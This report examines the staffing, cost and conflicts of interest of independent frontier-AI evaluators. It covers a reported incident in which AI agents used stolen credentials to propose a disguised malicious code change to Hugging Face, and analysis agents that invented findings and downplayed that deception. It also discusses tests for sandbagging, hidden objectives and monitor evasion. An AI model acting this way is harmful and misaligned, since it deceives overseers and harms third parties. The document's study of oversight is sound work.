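On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board for coordination. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their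 data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, which is a guess, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need more than 80 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free.

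At the top salary in METR's job postings, the investigators' 18 person-days on site would cost about $41,000, a tenth of the computing bill. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives that salary as $503,000 a year. The speed of the work also depended on OpenAI, which raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million over the three visits.

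The investigation covered seven agreed questions. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its planned fixes were adequate. A certifier deciding whether to restore a certificate after such an incident would have to answer at least the last two, so 18 person-days is best treated as a minimum.

### Three scenarios

From August to November 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6, released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before launch and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators certifying each version would have had to test about one a month, presumably including the cancelled one. Other developers may release new versions less often.

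The scenarios below assume that each developer has two new models a year that need a full assessment and 12 updates that need only a short comparison. The estimate of two person-years for a full assessment comes from the Apollo pilot. The estimate for an update, 0.1 person-years (22 working days) per risk area, is a guess.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Person-years needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 5 developers, 4 risk areas; 2 new models each at 2 person-years per area; 12 updates each at 0.1 person-years per area | 80 + 24 = 104 |
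| Two teams | The same, with a second team repeating everything | 208 |
| All public fine-tunes | 1 million a year, at one working day each | About 4,500 |

The one-team scenario looks affordable. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, 104 evaluators would cost $52 million a year. Two person-years would cost $1 million, which is the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderate-assurance audit, although their audit covers a whole company.

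Computing would add $16 million to this if each of the scenario's 40 full assessments, counting each risk area separately, used as much as the Hugging Face investigation did. Developers might again provide the computing free, but someone would still pay for it. The cost could also rise quickly. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI expects the most informative evaluations to be expensive.

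Spending a day on each of a million fine-tunes is not worth attempting, because a day is too short for a serious assessment and the field has far fewer than the 4,500 people required. Evaluators could instead spend a day on each of the 1,000 most downloaded models, which would take about 4.5 person-years, or test a random sample of 300 variants from a hosted fine-tuning service, which would take about 1.4 person-years. Neither approach would reliably find the one variant that somebody built to be dangerous, but a day's check of all million might miss it too.

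### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the one-team scenario gives a wide range:

| Changed assumption | People needed |
|---|---|
| A full assessment takes 0.5 person-years per area | 44 |
| An update takes 0.02 person-years per area (four or five days) | 85 |
| No change | 104 |
| A full assessment takes 4 person-years per area | 184 |
| Developers make weekly updates | 184 |
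| Evaluators spend half their time on other work | 208 |
| Every monthly version needs a full assessment | 480 |

The number of evaluators needed depends most on which versions require a full assessment. A cautious scheme that treated every monthly version as a new model would need more than four times as many people as the basic scheme. Developers, and any regulator worried about queues, would therefore have a practical argument for classifying most changes as minor.

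Evaluators will almost certainly have other work, including training new staff and writing new tests. Tests can take far longer to build than to run. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. Building a test is worth the time because several models can take it, but once one model has defeated a network in every run, that network is no longer much use for measuring the next model.

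Demand for evaluators may also grow. thezvi summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If developers release models twice as often as a result, the one-team scenario would need 208 people. A scheme that covers internal use would also have to count models that are never released to the public.

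Evaluators could also save some time. METR's 2026 pilot assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the pilot a step towards a replicable model and asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors. With such standards, evaluators would spend less time negotiating and more time testing.

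Adding people does not always make an assessment faster. If a six-person team takes four months, a developer on OpenAI's recent schedule will have produced three or four more versions before the team finishes. In principle, 24 people could do the same work in one month, but all of them would first have to learn how the company's systems work. The Hugging Face investigators needed their second and third visits partly because they had learned on the earlier ones what was missing. Keeping a permanent team inside each large developer would avoid much of this delay, which seems a better reason for embedding evaluators than any reduction in headcount.

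### How many evaluators there are

METR is the best-documented nonprofit evaluator. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that it has around 35 staff, and METR lists 25 people as technical staff. The UK institute is much larger. Its American counterpart, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is smaller and in some disarray.

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
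|---|---|---|
| METR | About 35, including 25 technical staff | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $60–80 million a year |
| CAISSI (United States) | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year |
| Vals AI | About 30 | $40 million raised in August 2026 |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 |

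The figure for AISI's technical staff comes from AISI. Its budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons with CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put it at about eight times. Vals AI is a for-profit company that mostly measures how well models do tasks in particular industries, so few of its 30 staff could start assessing catastrophic risk immediately. AVERI works mainly on how auditing should be done.

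Evaluators at Apollo and Transluce are harder to count. Apollo can spare six people for OpenAI, but not all of its staff time is available for assessments because it also does its own research, such as the work on reward-seeking listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Transluce has agreed to a six-week assessment at OpenAI and plans a second one of about eight weeks in early 2027.

A generous guess is that 250 technical people worldwide work at outside evaluators of the most capable models, including government institutes. If they spent a quarter of their time on assessments that could support a certificate, they would supply about 60 person-years. That is a little over half of what the one-team scenario requires and less than a third of what two teams would require. A few years of hiring could close the gap.

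### Money is easier to find than people

Funding for evaluators has grown very quickly. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, and announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

Hiring has not kept up. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent, not money. She had said earlier, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Both can be true, because a nonprofit that offers $503,000 has money to hire but still competes for the same few hundred researchers with companies that can offer shares.

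Governments find it even harder to hire evaluators. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By then, CAISI's budget had stayed at $10 million for three years. A bill from Jay Obernolte would raise it to $20 million, though he thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Money alone would not fix the centre, which had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November.

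The shortage also differs by subject. If staff are divided evenly, the one-team scenario needs 26 people in each of four risk areas. Finding 26 more people to test hacking should be feasible, since many companies already employ professionals to break into networks, and some of them could learn to work with AI agents. Biology is harder to staff because some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and the evaluator needs people who can tell whether a model's advice would really help someone make a pathogen and who can be trusted with the answer.

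Qualified evaluators are probably scarcest in alignment. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has spent years studying whether models deceive their overseers, and the companies keep hiring those who have. METR's whole technical staff would just about fill one team in this area, if it did nothing else. OpenAI's first four embedded assessors are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that all four will work on alignment, monitoring or the tests for them. This suits their skills, but it means one developer has engaged much of the available expertise in one area, and these agreements do not cover biology.

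### People and organisations are separate shortages

A hundred evaluators could work in four organisations or in 20. Andrew Freedman's estimate of a few dozen organisations suggests that the field already has enough of them. But it lacks organisations with enough staff to evaluate a large developer, and a second organisation to choose from in each subject.

The two-team scenario needs at least two qualified organisations in every risk area, because two teams from the same employer may share methods and mistakes. A third organisation in each area would be prudent if evaluators also had to rotate between developers. Today METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a dispute or conflict of interest ended its work with one of them, no other nonprofit has an obvious spare team to replace it.

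Having too many small evaluators would also cause problems. If five developers each had to deal with 20 evaluators, they would need 100 contracts, each with its own terms on access and confidentiality. With four evaluators, they would need only 20 contracts. Every evaluator also needs secure equipment, lawyers and someone to manage the money, which is a heavy burden for a team of five. A cap on how much income an evaluator may take from one developer would also favour having fewer evaluators, since each would need several clients.

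A reasonable target might be six to ten organisations with 15 to 40 assessors each, plus small specialist firms working as subcontractors. This is a judgement rather than a calculation. A target in that range would allow second opinions in each subject without splitting the scarcest experts into groups too small to be effective.

### Medical devices: raising the standard created a queue

The European Union ran short of certifiers after it adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess products ranging from hip implants to software that analyses scans. The new regulation required these bodies to qualify again, with tougher checks on their expertise and independence. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices they had sold for years.

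Europe had more than 50 notified bodies under the old medical device rules. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had qualified. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. An assessment commonly took 13 to 18 months. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

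The Union responded in 2023 by giving manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if they applied in time and met other conditions. Regulators also encouraged remote audits and the reuse of evidence from earlier assessments. The number of qualified notified bodies had risen to about 50 by 2025, eight years after the Union adopted the regulation.

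The Union had good reason to tighten its rules, because a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a valid certificate. But it reduced the supply of certifiers and increased the demand for certificates at the same time. An AI law could easily repeat this by requiring every evaluator to get a licence and every existing model to get a certificate by the same date. Licensing evaluators first and then phasing in the certification requirement, starting with new models from the largest developers, would be safer. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by giving developers a year from the first licence, but that year would begin for all of them once there was one licensed IVO with a free slot.

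A 15-month wait would also be worse for AI than for hip implants. If a developer released a new version every month, the model would be 15 versions out of date when its certificate arrived.

### Cryptography: the bottleneck was the reviewers

American federal agencies generally have to use encryption software and hardware that the government has validated. About 20 accredited private laboratories test these cryptographic modules. Reviewers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check each laboratory report before a certificate is issued.

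After FIPS 140-3 replaced the previous version of the standard, the wait for this government review grew to well over a year. Hiring more testers at the laboratories would not have shortened the wait, because finished reports were already waiting for review. NIST automated the testing of individual algorithms and began a project to automate more of the remaining tests. It also issued interim certificates, which require a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five.

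Certificates cover particular versions of a module, so updates had to wait in the queue too. A supplier that fixed a security flaw could have to choose between staying on the flawed version and releasing the fix without a certificate. NIST has a faster route for such repairs, but it is hard to avoid this choice entirely. AI developers would face it whenever they tightened a filter against a new jailbreak.

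For AI, the equivalent bottleneck could be the officials who license evaluators and read their reports. If five very large developers each received an IVO report every six months, the Under Secretary would have at least ten long technical reports to read each year, along with the companies' responses. A competent office of a few dozen people could manage that, but CAISI in its present state would struggle.

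### What AI agents can already do for an evaluator

AI could reduce the number of people needed, and evaluators already depend on it. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the review also found many cases of cheating, which would have been tedious to find by hand.

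Harder investigations had mixed results. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four human teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. That July, it reported that an AI agent given the same kind of puzzle solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. A different agent, which searched broadly for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted problems.

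Those agents ran on 2025 models, and today's would very likely do better, but the models they would have to audit have improved as well. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes a test that gave agents a second, unrelated task to do alongside their main one and had another model watch for it. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. An evaluator who can use only public models may therefore be at a disadvantage against a developer's unreleased ones.

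The Hugging Face investigation best shows what goes wrong in practice. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI agents, but they list heavy use of them among its main limitations. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

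The analysis agents also showed poor moral judgement. During the attack, one of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and gave the change an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

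About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, so it was partly investigating itself. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, if the developer being assessed allowed that company to receive its confidential transcripts. Running an open-weight model on the developer's premises might be easier to agree on, though the model would be somewhat less capable.

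### How far automation could cut the number

Suppose AI makes half the work of a full assessment ten times faster, including running tests and reading transcripts, while people still do the interviews, design and final judgement at the old speed. The work falls to

0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55

of what it was, so the 80 person-years for new models become 44. Short comparisons are more repetitive. If AI makes 90% of that work ten times faster, the 24 person-years for updates fall to about 4.6. The one-team scenario then needs about 49 people instead of 104. Even if the automated work took no time at all, it would still need about 42.

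Automation helps most where updates are frequent. With weekly updates, the original scenario needs 184 people, and the automated one needs about 64. Evaluators could then check many small changes that they would have to skip if they relied on human testers.

These savings depend on being able to check the AI's work quickly, which is true for short conversations. Suppose an AI grader has passed thousands of chat answers as harmless. If a person reads a random 300 of them and finds nothing harmful, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed answers are harmful. Reading 300 answers at two minutes each takes ten hours.

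The same check is impractical for long-running agents. A transcript of two million tokens takes about 111 hours to read at 300 tokens a minute, so one person would need about 19 years to read 300 such transcripts. Human checkers can instead read random excerpts or follow the AI's references back to the original text, as the Hugging Face investigators tried to do. The investigators found even that difficult because individual messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without much of the surrounding context.

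## Where conflicts of interest arise

Hiring enough evaluators won't help much if they have reasons to go easy on the companies they assess. Few are likely to lie outright, but they may make a series of small choices that favor the client, such as accepting a narrower question, skipping a test the client dislikes, or writing "no evidence of risk" where "we could not tell" would be more accurate. Readers rarely see these choices, but they can learn from the contract and disclosures where the pressure came from.

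| Source of conflict | How it could bend a verdict | What to look for in the contract or report |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract | The fee, its share of the evaluator's income, and any payment tied to a result or launch date |
| Need for continued access | The developer can decline to invite the evaluator back | Short terms that the developer alone can renew or end |
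| Other business with the developer | The assessment earns less than consulting or sales do | A list of every other contract between the two organisations |
| Shares | A bad finding makes the shareholder poorer | Declarations by individual assessors, and by the evaluator's investors and donors |
| Job moves | Assessors judge former colleagues or hope for an offer | Each assessor's past employers, and a waiting period before changing sides |
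| Reviewing one's own advice | Finding a fault means admitting a mistake | Earlier projects with the developer, and who worked on them |
| Developer control over publication | Findings disappear or become milder | Approval clauses, limits on redactions, and a right to disclose that text is missing |

### Wanting to be invited back

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission to do its work. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. METR takes no money from AI companies, so in its case the pressure presumably comes from needing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on California's auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back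 in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Evaluators have little reason to invent a weakness of their own, so this testimony is fairly credible, but it doesn't show how much the pressure changes a report. The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence on that. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's comments.

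### Credit ratings before 2008

Economists have measured what happens when clients choose and pay their evaluators, mostly by studying credit ratings. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

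Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference in timing to compare the agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings while only it charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too in 1974. S&P raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, which is hard to explain except by the new source of income.

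A bond issuer could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20% chance of overrating a bond by mistake. An issuer who sees all three opinions and publishes only the best will get an inflated rating 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning several confidential assessments and publishing only the most favorable.

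Not all of the credit rating agencies' errors before the 2008 crisis were honest mistakes. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 securities backed by pools of debt and found that a leading agency often gave the AAA grade to a larger part of a security than its own main model supported. The agency made the largest adjustments where the model's results were least favourable, and those securities were later downgraded more severely. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. This is weaker evidence of bias, because almost everyone had misjudged house prices.

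*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, won business, the older agencies' ratings became more favourable to issuers and worse at predicting default. More AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers were free to choose among them.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the credit rating agencies' mistakes. That comparison may become more apt than it is today. Many pension funds could buy only highly rated bonds, so issuers badly needed high ratings, whereas an AI developer can sell its model without a certificate. If laws or large customers start to require one, developers will have much more reason to shop for a lenient evaluator.

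### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client and decided to do so. An internal email about the meeting noted that fees might reach $100 million a year. The following month, after complaints from Enron, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a technical specialist who had objected to some of the company's accounting, from Enron matters. Andersen had also billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, and then audited the accounts that depended on them. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

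The case combined several of the conflicts in the table, so it can't show which one caused the harm. Larger studies of side business have had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of managing their reported profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between the fees for these services and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. The evidence that side business biases evaluators is therefore weaker than the evidence about issuers who pay for their ratings.

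Arthur Andersen does not seem to have been an unusually bad firm. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, found that its large clients had to correct their published accounts about as often as clients of other big auditors.

### Job offers and shares

An AI evaluator who hopes for a job with a developer might soften a finding or work harder to impress. Both motives are probably common, given how hard developers compete for evaluators' staff. Research on credit analysts has found evidence of both effects. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who left to join a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before they moved. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when a bank job was more likely.

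Owning shares in the assessed company creates a clear conflict, because the owner loses money if a bad report lowers their value. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But a ban on shares held by staff doesn't cover an evaluator's investors. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses the models of Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

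### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which covers attacks on models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. That is about $200 million a year each, nearly four times the estimated staff cost of the one-team scenario for five developers.

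AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Of the arrangements described here, this one most resembles Andersen's position at Enron. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture seems to fail.

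Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and Accenture will evaluate other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That should make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic for evaluation work, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest from their joint sales business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

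METR's agreement with Anthropic is much stronger. METR's six embedded employees can use internal systems about as freely as Anthropic's risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. That separation limits leaks, but METR could still lose those other projects if it quarrels with Anthropic.

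Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but it means SecureBio is writing a report on a company that will use the experience to decide whether to promote it.

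### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods and publication. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing resources. Press reports focused on access and did not establish whether OpenAI also pays for the assessors' time.

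Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. It will write one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

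The rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers won't know what the information was.

Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI could also create a conflict of interest. Apollo helped stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developer's control. If the earlier work influenced that training, Apollo's report should explain how. The collaboration does not only count against Apollo, since the joint research also produced the unwelcome finding that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions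 as training progresses.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

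During its six weeks on site, Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The longer assessment planned for early 2027 would also cover how test results influence release decisions. Transluce therefore has to judge OpenAI's tests while hoping OpenAI will grant it better access for the later assessment.

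Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire's advice changes how OpenAI trains a model, someone else should assess the result.

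| Arrangement | Who pays | What evaluators may see | What they may publish | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access planned; more limited so far | Details unsettled; Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Potentially anything, under that approval right |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Most internal systems | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow categories agreed in advance |
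| Apollo at OpenAI | Fees unclear; OpenAI supplies computing | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with their limitations | Confidential information, including evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, under its policy of refusing AI companies' money | Checkpoints and records from one training run | Publication terms not detailed in press reports | Confidential information, by OpenAI's standard practice |
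| Transluce at OpenAI | Fees unclear; OpenAI supplies computing | Selected models, alignment tests, safety documents and approved staff | Findings on the tests | Results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Internals of models during training | Some lessons and findings | Unclear |

### The gap between pledge and contract

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts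 Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

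OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims.

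The critics are right about the September pledge, because an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to a colleague. But the pilots are an improvement on a week of testing over the internet, and they plausibly satisfy the looser White House accord that OpenAI signed later that month.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's talks had progressed by 8 October, and its agreement with METR, announced a week later, largely allows the freedom Amodei described, but its terms for new evaluators do not. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked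 with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

### What a controlled report looks like

The details a developer has good reason to keep secret may also be the ones readers need to judge a risk. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such contracts, the definition of "confidential" largely determines what an evaluator can publish without asking the company.

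The terms of METR's work have varied. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

The monitoring pilot at OpenAI that summer had tighter terms in one respect. CNA reports that METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so readers might not know to allow for missing information. The evaluators expected more openness in future work.

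Some attempts to protect secrets create new conflicts. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it could also leave a small evaluator dependent on a single developer and reluctant to offend it. Another measure would have the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work, which might discourage other staff from speaking freely to the evaluators.

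### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three employees and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees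 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe that breach. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

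The Wall Street Journal later reported more details, which Free Press Journal summarised in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of passing design information to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who co-wrote the Hugging Face report. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some chats on the messaging app Signal were set to delete themselves. The three deny the leak. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details.

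Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone for leaking and good legal reasons not to explain the dismissal. Self-deleting messages are weak evidence either way, since security-conscious people often use them.

The dismissals could weaken outside assessments even if they were justified. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator who interviews frightened staff may hear nothing alarming and be wrongly reassured. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's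 recommendations.

### What protects an evaluator's judgement

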